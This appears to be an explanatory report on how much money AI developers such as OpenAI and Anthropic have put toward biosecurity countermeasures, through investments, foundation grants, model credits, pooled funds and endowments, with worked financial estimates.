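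Neither Seetharaman nor TechInformed reports a customer, milestone or delivery date for either company, so outsiders have little to measure progress against. A licensed product is too much to expect after one year, but animal results for a first candidate or a signed contract with a health agency would be a fair test.

Some of OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest in the deal. Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman, an OpenAI board member, had invested in Helix Nano and received shares in Red Queen Bio as a result. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake that the company valued at less than $2,500. OpenAI told Seetharaman that these executives took no part in the approval, which came from its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict. Kwon also said OpenAI would consider investing in more companies like this.

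### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised

A grant is simpler than an investment because the recipient owes nothing except the agreed work. Large companies often make grants through a separate foundation that they have given shares to. The foundation gets cash by selling the shares or collecting any dividends, and its board decides who receives the money.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It took its present name in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider the public interest as well as shareholders. The foundation owns about a quarter of that company, a stake worth about $125 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

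The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (WTOP News, 2025) reported in December that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. Its first grants went to more than 200 community groups, including dance companies and news organisations, and had little to do with either purpose. A youth orchestra programme in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to look into an app that would record the conductor's comments at rehearsals.

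In 2026 the foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community projects. Only life sciences and AI resilience count towards the $25 billion promise. Even if the entire $1 billion counted, the foundation would need 25 years at that pace to keep its promise. Taylor describes the year as the start of a rapid expansion, so the pace may well increase, but no published schedule requires it to.

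By June 2026, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI-resilience grants, according to Zaremba. The agreements were still in progress, although some headlines described the money as already paid. The programme covers biological threats, cyber-attacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but Zaremba gives no figure for any of them. There is no evidence that the four areas receive equal shares, which would be about $32 million each.

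Countermeasures would then have to compete with prevention, detection and protective equipment for the biological part of the money. Zaremba prefers defences that work against any pathogen, and a vaccine platform or a drug against a whole family of viruses fits that preference much better than another anthrax vaccine.

### The foundation's grants so far

The foundation's largest named biosecurity grant is $17.2 million for detection work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new outbreaks and also tests AI models for biological risk (SecureBio, *Building a three day early warning*). SecureBio sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding beforehand which microbes to look for, so it could detect an engineered virus that isn't on any list of known threats.

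SecureBio now needs fourteen days to turn a sample into a result officials can act on. It plans to cut this to three days within a year, mostly by moving samples faster and automating laboratory and computing steps. The grant will also extend the nasal swab programme to three more cities and pay for sequencing supplies. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but had been running well below that because the supplies are expensive.

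If infections doubled every three days (an invented rate), an alarm eleven days earlier would come when about one-thirteenth as many people had been infected. The 100-day timeline for a vaccine would also start sooner. Earlier detection may be a better use of $17.2 million than an early vaccine trial, but it isn't spending on a countermeasure, and SecureBio says that a system able to protect a whole country would need much more money. The grant may pay only for detection work, which SecureBio keeps separate from its testing of AI models.

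The foundation has announced larger grants for general health. The first, in April 2026, was for $100 million and began with Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers everywhere can use. One recipient, the University of North Carolina, will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. Because each of these vaccines treats one patient's tumour and does not protect against an outbreak, the grant should not be counted as vaccine funding here.

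Two other projects in the same programme could help countermeasure developers indirectly. OpenADMET will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes small-molecule drugs, which include many antivirals. CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed or abandoned drugs, including their makers' correspondence with the FDA. Access to such files might have spared VaxGen some of its wasted tests. Neither project is specific to biological threats, so the grants belong under general health.

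Community grants are another funding stream. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $50 million for community organisations, including the orchestra programme, and a commitment of another $50 million in 2026.

### The grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative

In August 2026, OpenAI announced support for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes. The money came from the company, not the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) appeared under the company's Global Affairs heading, and the grants fulfil a promise in the company's April 2026 policy paper.

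NTI will study whether the law allows organisations in different countries to share information about AI models' biological capabilities, the risks and ways to reduce them. It will then design a basic system for sharing that information. The results of this policy research are due in 2027. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American (*OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*) that differing national rules leave laboratories and developers unsure what they may discuss.

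The sum is small, since NTI is one of 14 recipients sharing $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each. Neither OpenAI nor NTI has said how much NTI gets. The recipients may also receive credits for OpenAI's models, almost certainly limited to $1 million for all 14 together. OpenAI's announcement and *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) both give that limit, whereas Scientific American reports a limit of $1 million each, which would allow a total of $14 million.

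### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a much larger endowment in October 2026, shortly before its stock market listing. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts the holding at about 847 million shares. They were worth $75.3 billion at the closing price on 20 November, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives as $88.91.

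The board may also add another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the baseline as the offer price of $83, so the next addition could come at $124.50. At the offer price, the 847 million shares were worth $70.3 billion. At $124.50, with the extra 2 percent, the fund would hold about 1.19 billion shares worth $148 billion, more than double its value at the offer price.

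This is closer than a seed round to the Red Queen Bio founders' idea of defences that keep pace with AI. The link is loose, though, because a share price follows expected profits. If free open-weight models became as capable as Anthropic's, the biological risk could rise while the company's shares fell. The board also has discretion over each addition, so the rule allows growth but does not guarantee it.

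Anthropic owns the whole fund, which is a limited liability company (LLC). Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code so that it could switch between kinds of giving. An LLC can make grants, buy shares in a vaccine company or promise to purchase doses without the limits that tax law places on a charity. This flexibility helps with countermeasures because a product may need a grant at one stage and a guaranteed buyer at another.

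That freedom comes with weaker outside control. US law makes most private foundations distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, publish a list of their grants and avoid most dealings with their main donors. An LLC has none of these duties. Until the fund sells or gives away its shares, the wealth stays inside Anthropic's corporate group, under managers whom Anthropic can appoint and replace. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It has also promised a public-benefit report and more detail about the fund's governance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

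News reports do not list biosecurity among the fund's purposes. Anthropic gives the example of the labour market, where it says AI could cause instability for many workers. It mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible methods. The Straits Times repeats these uses, and The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* also singles out the labour market. A vaccine programme would fit the fund's broad aim of public benefit, but Anthropic has not committed to funding one.

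As of 21 November, the fund had not given any money away, Faisal reported. UA.News describes $200 million for research on AI and workers as the fund's first announced commitment, but that pledge is older than the fund. Anthropic wrote in October that it had "already committed" the money, and The Straits Times calls it previously announced. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, but a company representative told TechCrunch that this did not come from the fund either.

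Anthropic's employees may become a more important source of biosecurity money than the fund. TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charities of their choice. The company has promised to add three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff, a match that could be worth about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give and has long funded work on pandemics. Thousands of separate donors are less likely than one corporate fund to follow the company's priorities. But some of the shares may go into accounts from which donors recommend grants later, so charities could wait years for the cash.

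### How much has gone to countermeasures

The table sorts the announced payments by what they buy. It leaves out credits and model access, including the £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic may contribute to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) says this contribution is not cash.

| Payment | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
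| Red Queen Bio seed round, all investors | $15 million | Countermeasures |
| Valthos funding, all investors | $30 million | Software for detecting threats and updating countermeasures |
| OpenAI Foundation grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million | Detection |
| OpenAI grants to 14 projects, including NTI's | $1 million | Policy, mostly unrelated to biology |
| OpenAI Foundation grants for Alzheimer's disease and health data | More than $225 million | General health |
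| OpenAI Foundation community grants, paid and promised | $100 million | Community projects |
| OpenAI Foundation AI-resilience grants, in progress in June 2026 | More than $130 million | No published breakdown |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None by 21 November 2026 | Labour market named as an example |

Only $15 million clearly went to countermeasures. Counting all of Valthos's funding would raise the total to $45 million, and adding SecureBio's grant brings identifiable biosecurity cash to $62.2 million. The start-up figures include other investors' money, so they are upper limits on what OpenAI paid. Countermeasure funding could also be higher, mainly because the $130 million for AI resilience may include countermeasure grants that the foundation hasn't yet described. That $130 million may also include SecureBio's grant, so adding up the table's rows could count the grant twice.

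BARDA's 2026 budget for advanced development is 70 times the Red Queen Bio round. Even the $62.2 million is about a fifth of the White House's proposed cut to that budget. On this evidence, company cash has not yet changed how many countermeasures reach patients. Small sums do the most good in early work that no government is funding, and company cash may have started some work of that kind.

### An endowment made of the donor's own shares

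The endowments could pay for far more, but each endowment's value depends on the share price of the company that created it. The table shows yearly payouts of 1 and 5 percent on the 847 million shares in Anthropic's fund, at the 20 November closing price and at 60 percent below it. The rates are illustrative because Anthropic has not announced one.

| | At $88.91 a share | At $35.56 a share |
|---|---|---|
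| Value of the fund | $75.3 billion | $30.1 billion |
| Payout of 1% a year | $753 million | $301 million |
| Payout of 5% a year | $3.77 billion | $1.51 billion |

At the higher price, a 5 percent payout would exceed the $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year needed to develop, produce and stockpile vaccines for 11 epidemic diseases. But the fund will have many other uses for its money. A tenth of the payout would give countermeasures $377 million a year, roughly the cost of early development of vaccines for those diseases. At the lower price, a tenth would be $151 million, less than half of that cost.

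A newly listed company's share price is quite likely to swing widely. Faisal reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. By the close on 20 November, the fund had lost about $7 billion on paper, slightly more than the $6.7 billion that Congress gave four health agencies for countermeasures in 2025.

A sponsor can't cut a vaccine trial by 60 percent halfway through, because it has already recruited volunteers and booked a factory, and a half-finished trial may produce no useful result. The fund could protect the trial by promising a fixed sum in dollars, but it would then have to sell many more shares when the price was low. To keep paying $3.77 billion a year at $35.56 a share, it would have to sell 106 million shares a year, or 12.5 percent of its original holding. If the price never recovered, the fund would run out of shares in eight years.

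Shares in an AI developer might fall because of ordinary competition, but they might also fall because someone had used an AI model in a biological attack and investors feared lawsuits or new laws. In that case, the endowment would lose much of its value just when the world most needed vaccines.

The usual protection is to sell some of the shares and buy safer assets. If the fund had moved half of its $75.3 billion into government bonds that held their value, a 60 percent fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the total by 30 percent, to $52.7 billion. But the fund couldn't sell half of its 847 million shares quickly without pushing the price down, because that is more than two-fifths of the number sold in Anthropic's record base offering, about 980 million. Executives whose own wealth is in the same shares would also have a reason to delay the sale.

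Basing payouts on the fund's average value would soften the effect of a fall without requiring it to sell shares early. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its average value over the past three years, the payout would be about $3 billion in the first year after the fall, $2.3 billion in the second and $1.5 billion in the third. These figures ignore the shares sold along the way. Grantees would have two years to finish trials or find another funder.

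For a single trial, the fund could sell enough shares at the start to cover the whole cost and keep the proceeds in cash. A $300 million trial would require selling 3.4 million shares at the 20 November price, or 0.4 percent of the holding. After a 60 percent fall in the share price, it would require selling 8.4 million.

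## Company credits and model access

AI developers have promised biodefence more in services than in cash, at least at their own prices for those services. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered one British laboratory up to £200 million (about $268 million) in credits, model access and technical help, more than four times the $62.2 million in identifiable cash for biosecurity. In-kind contributions can give a laboratory tools it might not otherwise get, but their stated value can far exceed what they add to its budget.

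### How credits and restricted access work

A credit is a prepaid balance that the recipient can spend only on the donor's services. A laboratory usually connects its software to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, and deducts the charge from the balance. Compute credits pay for computer time instead, so the laboratory may be able to use them to run other software.

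Trusted access is permission to use a model that an AI company releases only to vetted users. It is separate from credits, since a laboratory could have permission and still pay full price.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which began in May 2026, sponsors vetted groups' use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's biology model. The application page, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, invites academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and small to midsized companies to apply. Applicants must explain what they will build, why AI helps, how they will control access to the model and prevent misuse, and how they will share their results. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing results.

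Successful applicants use the model for free. In its launch announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also promises them "launch support". The application form asks for a budget, including what applicants could do with different levels of funding, but the only support it specifies is free use of the model. Recipients therefore still have to pay their scientists and programmers, secure their data and test the model's suggestions in a laboratory.

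Government agencies apply through a separate route. According to OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, they get access for limited tasks and authorised users, and experts review the model's scientific output.

OpenAI can monitor what users do and can narrow or revoke their access "as circumstances change". It also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful. The plan takes its definition of this research from a US executive order "or any successor U.S. government framework". A new US definition could therefore change the permitted uses for a laboratory in another country, unless the laboratory's own agreement set different terms.

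### The first users of Rosalind Biodefense

Several of the first partners work on prevention. Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA use the model to screen DNA-synthesis orders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Fourth Eon screens orders by what a sequence would do, so it may catch new designs that don't match any known dangerous sequence.

Three other partners do work more closely related to countermeasures. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests to design possible countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens altered enzymes for use in treatments. CEPI also received access.

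OpenAI's launch announcement contains plans and hopes from these partners but no results. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI was applying the model to its 100 Days Mission and to the Bundibugyo outbreak. OpenAI makes a weaker claim, that it was giving access to CEPI, which was working on those problems. It doesn't describe any task that CEPI had done with the model. There is no published evidence that GPT-Rosalind has sped up the development of a Bundibugyo vaccine.

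CEPI's cash had a much clearer use. BioCentury's *The race for a vaccine against rare Ebola virus* (2026) reported in June that CEPI was committing more than $60 million to Bundibugyo vaccine candidates, all still months from human testing. According to Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, the money would buy preclinical tests, phase 1 trials, doses for later trials, and the virus stock from which manufacturers start production. CEPI could not have paid for any of these with model credits.

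The best public laboratory result Buntz could find for OpenAI came from outside the programme. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory run by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40 percent. Cheaper proteins could help vaccine developers, but Buntz points out that the result also depended on the robots, access to published research and human preparation of samples.

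OpenAI's published test scores suggest that an early version of GPT-Rosalind was more efficient than the company's general model, GPT-5.5, but hardly more accurate. On GeneBench, a set of long data-analysis problems in genetics, OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4 percent, and that GPT-Rosalind used 31 percent fewer tokens. These figures imply about 53 percent more performance per token, close to the 53.7 percent advertised on OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*. Nearly all of that gain comes from using fewer tokens. At the same price per token, a laboratory could run about 45 percent more analyses with the same credits, but most of the answers would still be wrong on problems this hard. These scores are for a version older than GPT-Rosalind-6.

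### Who pays for what in OpenAI's action plan

OpenAI's action plan divides biodefence work between the company and governments. The table gives the division in four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI offers | What OpenAI asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Models that review evidence, analyse data and suggest research directions | Choose priority threats, fund places to validate results, strengthen manufacturing and delivery |
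| Early warning | Tools that help experts interpret genetic, clinical and environmental data | Define the most important tasks and provide settings for testing |
| Preparedness and response | Help with diagnostics, outbreak models and planning | Run exercises and find out where staff need better data, training or purchasing rules |
| Measurement | Evaluations and high-level findings | Help to check results and agree on shared benchmarks |

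Under the plan, governments would also support surge capacity, the ability to raise production quickly in an emergency. This division of work makes sense because OpenAI knows how to build models but has no experience manufacturing vaccines. The company writes that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing.

The plan leaves almost all the costs to governments, including the factories, late-stage trials and stockpiles that make up most of the estimated cost for 11 epidemic diseases. If OpenAI's tools produced twice as many good candidates, governments would need more money for trials. The plan specifies no amount for OpenAI to spend on validation or manufacturing.

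OpenAI wants measurements that separate promising demonstrations from validated progress, and says its work should be judged by whether it leads to faster scientific responses, more effective countermeasures and stronger institutions. By that demanding standard, the number of organisations with access to GPT-Rosalind is weak evidence that the programme is working.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

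The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 as part of a wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The Cabinet Office gave it two initial tasks, detecting emerging biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Only the second is countermeasure work, and the government did not say how it would divide the money between them.

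The public contribution is £100 million. The companies' commitments differ in form:

| Company | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possible access to Gemini and its science models | None given |
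| Basecamp Research, a British AI and biology company | Access to its biology models and technical expertise | None given |

OpenAI's £100 million is for credits alone, and model access is additional. Anthropic's figure is a maximum that also includes access and staff help, so its credits may be worth less than £100 million. The Cabinet Office did not explain how either company had priced its contribution.

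The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, and the government hopes it will have enough freedom to move as fast as a company. Its design follows that of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The government wants philanthropic donors to add money later. The laboratory will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for health emergencies and work out how to regulate drugs designed with AI.

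Stan noted that the government had named no director, site or start date for the laboratory at the launch. The Cabinet Office said it would give details of the scientific advisory committee later. The government also did not say how long the £100 million had to last. Over four years it would provide £25 million a year, enough for a sizeable research institute, but over ten years it would provide only £10 million a year.

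On the same day, the government announced a separate £65 million for developing countermeasures against pathogens, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. This smaller sum received less attention than the laboratory but is the part of the package that most clearly pays for countermeasures. Other companies also prefer to give services. Earlier in October, the chip maker Nvidia pledged $250 million, in computing power rather than cash, to British AI safety research.

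### Anthropic and the Gates Foundation

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership. The total includes grants, credits for Anthropic's Claude models and technical support, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a dollar amount for each. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the foundation provides the grant money, programme design and expertise, and Anthropic provides the credits and its technical staff's time.

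On that account, none of the cash comes from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*, however, describes the whole sum as Anthropic's commitment and calls it four times the size of OpenAI's $50 million agreement with the same foundation. Without a breakdown of the $200 million, it is unclear which AI company gave more.

Little of the partnership is biodefence. Its largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries, and the rest covers education and economic mobility, including help for small farmers. The health researchers will start with polio, the virus that causes cervical cancer, and dangerous pregnancy disorders. They will use Claude to screen possible vaccines and treatments before preclinical work begins. Other projects aim to improve forecasts of malaria and tuberculosis and to help health ministries detect outbreaks. These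 are good uses of the money, and better screening methods might later help with epidemic diseases, but it would be wrong to count the $200 million as countermeasure funding.

### What £100 million in credits is worth

Suppose a company gives a laboratory £100 million in credits, measured at the list price ordinary customers pay, and the laboratory uses half of them before they expire. The gift then has at least three different values.

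A company's cost of providing credits depends on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, a margin of about 85 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI's margin was 39 percent in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

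In a third estimate, *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, counts half of Anthropic's research and development spending as a cost of serving customers, which lowers the margin to 55.5 percent. The choice of half is arbitrary, but it makes sense to count some of the spending because the company has to keep paying for new models. Those released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

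| Assumed margin | Cost if the laboratory uses all £100 million | Cost if it uses half |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (OpenAI, first quarter of 2026) | £61 million | £30.5 million |
| 55.5% (Anthropic, with half of research costs) | £44.5 million | £22.3 million |
| 85% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | £15 million | £7.5 million |

The margin that excludes research costs is the better guide to the cost of one gift, because Anthropic would have developed its models anyway. However, both margins are averages across all of a company's products, and a specialised biology model may cost more to run.

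The cost could also be much higher if the company is short of computing power. Anthropic told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so a laboratory's requests may displace those of paying customers. The £50 million of used credits would then cost Anthropic up to £50 million in lost sales. It could rent more computers instead, but at a higher price. Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

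When a laboratory uses £50 million in credits donated by an AI company, the credits are worth that much to it only if it would otherwise have bought the same services with its own money. If it would have spent only £20 million on them, the gift frees £20 million for other purposes. The remaining £30 million of use may still produce something valuable, but the laboratory would not have paid that price for it.

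A gift of credits or model access can have a headline value of £100 million, cost the company £7.5 million and free £20 million of the laboratory's budget. The £7.5 million is the relevant figure for judging whether the company is bearing a fair share of the risk, while a laboratory director planning next year's work needs the £20 million figure.

### Why credits and cash don't add up

The British government's headline figure of up to £300 million for its new laboratory adds the companies' credits to public cash. A simple rule gives a better estimate of a laboratory's budget:

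usable budget = cash + the spending that credits replace

A hypothetical laboratory has £100 million in cash, £200 million in credits and a £300 million research plan. The plan includes £50 million for AI models and computing, and £250 million for staff, equipment, animal studies and early trials. The credits can cover only the £50 million for models and computing, and the cash covers £100 million of the rest. The laboratory can therefore fund only half its plan, and it has £150 million in credits left over.

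Some laboratories could use far more computing than this, because automated AI agents can work through huge numbers of designs without waiting for a scientist to type a question. But if the British laboratory had 100 researchers and five years (both invented figures) to spend £200 million in credits, it would have to use £400,000 of credits per researcher each year. Testing the resulting designs would also cost cash. Extra credits may therefore worsen the cash shortage by producing more candidates than the laboratory can afford to test.

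### Access that money can't buy

The best argument for in-kind support is that some of it isn't for sale to everyone. OpenAI reviews an organisation before allowing it to use GPT-Rosalind through the API, so a vaccine laboratory with a large grant could not buy access without approval. Help from a company's engineers can be just as hard to buy, and a small laboratory might benefit more from two engineers for six months than from another million pounds in credits.

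A company can approve a qualified laboratory to use a restricted model without donating anything, since it can charge the usual price and a public funder could pay the bill. Access is also scarce because the company chose to restrict the model. That choice may be right, since an attacker could misuse the same abilities, but making an exception for a qualified defender requires little from the company beyond vetting and monitoring. It makes sense to value access by what the laboratory can do with it, and not to count it as a dollar amount in the company's contribution.

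Speed is another advantage, though it may be a smaller one than it seems. OpenAI announced CEPI's access on 29 May 2026, within two weeks of the World Health Organization declaring the Bundibugyo outbreak an international emergency. A company can open an account as soon as it approves the user, without building anything. But CEPI committed cash almost as quickly, because it already had money and staff in place. By 10 June, BioCentury was reporting a commitment of more than $60 million. Credits would save more time for an agency that had to wait for a legislature to vote on its budget.

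### Dependence on the donor

A laboratory that builds its work around one company's model may find it hard to switch to another. Its programmers write software for that model, its scientists learn the model's weaknesses, and its records refer to a particular version. If the company withdraws that version halfway through a project, the laboratory may have to repeat its checks with a new one. A change in safety rules could also block questions that the model used to answer. Either decision would delay a vaccine project, even if the company had good reasons for it.

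The British laboratory has some protection because it has several suppliers, and Google DeepMind could become another important one. It launched a biological resilience programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs in July 2026 and has more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. However, the laboratory can't spend OpenAI's credits with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if OpenAI withdrew access, the unused part of its £100 million might become worthless. Open-weight models offer a more durable backup, since a laboratory can keep a copy of the version it has tested. Contract terms on notice and exit can reduce the remaining risk.

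Free credits also help the donor win customers. OpenAI describes Rosalind as its life sciences brand, and promotes the biodefence programme on the same page as the commercial product. On another page, it offers GPT-Rosalind to businesses and, after a review, to government and public health teams. Buntz reports that the company already had a $200 million pilot with the US Defense Department and had deployed its models at three national laboratories. OpenAI's action plan lists "modernizing procurement pathways" as a task for governments, which could help them buy AI as well as get vaccines faster.

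The sales advantage may repay the whole gift. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example uses its £50 million of credits and then buys £5 million of model use a year at list price. At an 85 percent margin, the company earns £4.25 million a year after serving costs and recovers the £7.5 million cost of its gift in less than two years. At a 39 percent margin, it earns £1.95 million a year and needs more than fifteen years to recover £30.5 million. Credits could therefore be a cheap way for a high-margin company to find a customer, but a real sacrifice for a company with lower margins.

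## Pooled industry funds and purchase commitments

AI companies could also combine their money, either in a shared fund that pays for research or in a joint promise to buy finished products. A shared fund can back enough projects to survive several failures, and a laboratory can apply once to the fund instead of separately to each company. Drug companies have pooled money for antibiotics, and technology companies have done so for carbon removal. AI developers have one small shared fund, and none of the biosecurity projects it has described would develop a countermeasure.

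### Why each company is tempted to underpay

A vaccine that limits the damage from an AI-assisted attack would spare every AI company some of the resulting lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, whoever paid for the vaccine. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for a rival to pay.

Suppose companies A and B can each put $100 million into a vaccine programme, and every $100 million spent lowers each company's expected losses by $60 million. (These figures are invented.) The table shows each company's net gain or loss in millions of dollars.

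| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains 20, B gains 20 | A loses 40, B gains 60 |
| A doesn't pay | A gains 60, B loses 40 | Neither gains nor loses |

A is $40 million better off keeping its money whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, although each would be $20 million better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public's gain from the vaccine, which would be much larger than either company's.

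The companies can solve this problem by signing a contract that binds each of them only if the other signs too. A then gains $20 million by signing and nothing by refusing, so it signs. Such an agreement is harder to reach with more companies. A third company that benefits equally would gain $120 million by staying out while A and B pay, but only $80 million by joining them. A and B could refuse to pay unless it joins, but then any one company could block the whole fund.

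A company may still pay alone if it gets something that its rivals don't. If a donation under A's own name also brought it $50 million in goodwill and new customers, A would gain $10 million by paying even if B did nothing. This may be why AI companies have put far more into programmes that carry their own names than into their shared fund. The pledges that OpenAI and Anthropic both made to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab fall between these two kinds of funding, though neither company has said that its pledge depended on the other's.

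### The AI Safety Fund

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, in October 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial commitment at more than $10 million, including money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes it as a $12 million fund, which is less than the $17.2 million the OpenAI Foundation gave to SecureBio alone.

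The Forum doesn't break the total down by donor. Observer (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund at the time. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and have seats on its board, but the Forum's list of the fund's supporters includes only the four founding companies. Amazon and Meta may support the Forum's work in other ways, but their absence from the list is what one would expect from the payoff table, since companies that arrive after a fund has started can benefit from its research without paying for it.

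The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. Its biosecurity grants have mostly paid for ways to test AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two of them:

- SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research.
- Nemesys Insights, a research firm, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help someone misuse bacteria.

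The second round of grants, listed in full in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, funded more tests of this kind by SecureBio and the British company Faculty AI. These tests help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. The round also funded work at the California Institute of Technology to detect proteins designed to imitate dangerous ones.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, first administered the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. All six members of the Forum's board work for its member companies, so the donors' industry body now manages grants for research that may embarrass the donors. The Forum did choose the second-round projects from more than 100 proposals.

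The AI Safety Fund can have little money left. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's director puts the total allocated at more than $10 million. The Forum says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that the remainder will go to narrow research projects on urgent problems. In September 2026, the newest item about the fund on the Forum's list of latest news was the December 2025 grant announcement. When the fund started, OpenAI expected further contributions, but the Forum has not announced a new round of donations.

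### The drug industry's antibiotic fund

The closest medical precedent is the much larger AMR Action Fund, named after antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes become able to survive drugs. More than 20 drug companies launched the fund in July 2020. They pledged nearly $1 billion and aimed to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030, according to the European Investment Bank's announcement *New AMR Action Fund steps in to save collapsing antibiotic pipeline* (2020).

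The companies had reasons to contribute rather than wait. They paid an average of less than $50 million each, spread over a decade. They also sell cancer drugs and other treatments that are much riskier for patients when antibiotics fail. The fund buys shares in small companies, so the donors may get some of their money back.

Those small companies had trouble paying for human trials because antibiotics have a market problem similar to that of countermeasures. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, so few patients buy it. Several antibiotic companies had gone bankrupt before 2020.

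The AMR Action Fund made its first two investments in April 2022, in Adaptive Phage Therapeutics and Venatorx Pharmaceuticals. CIDRAP's *AMR Action Fund announces its first investments* (2022) reported that the fund planned to invest more than $100 million that year. The fund's *How We Invest* now lists 14 past and present portfolio companies, but not the amounts invested. They include developers of antifungal drugs and a company that makes a diagnostic test, so not all of the money is for antibiotics.

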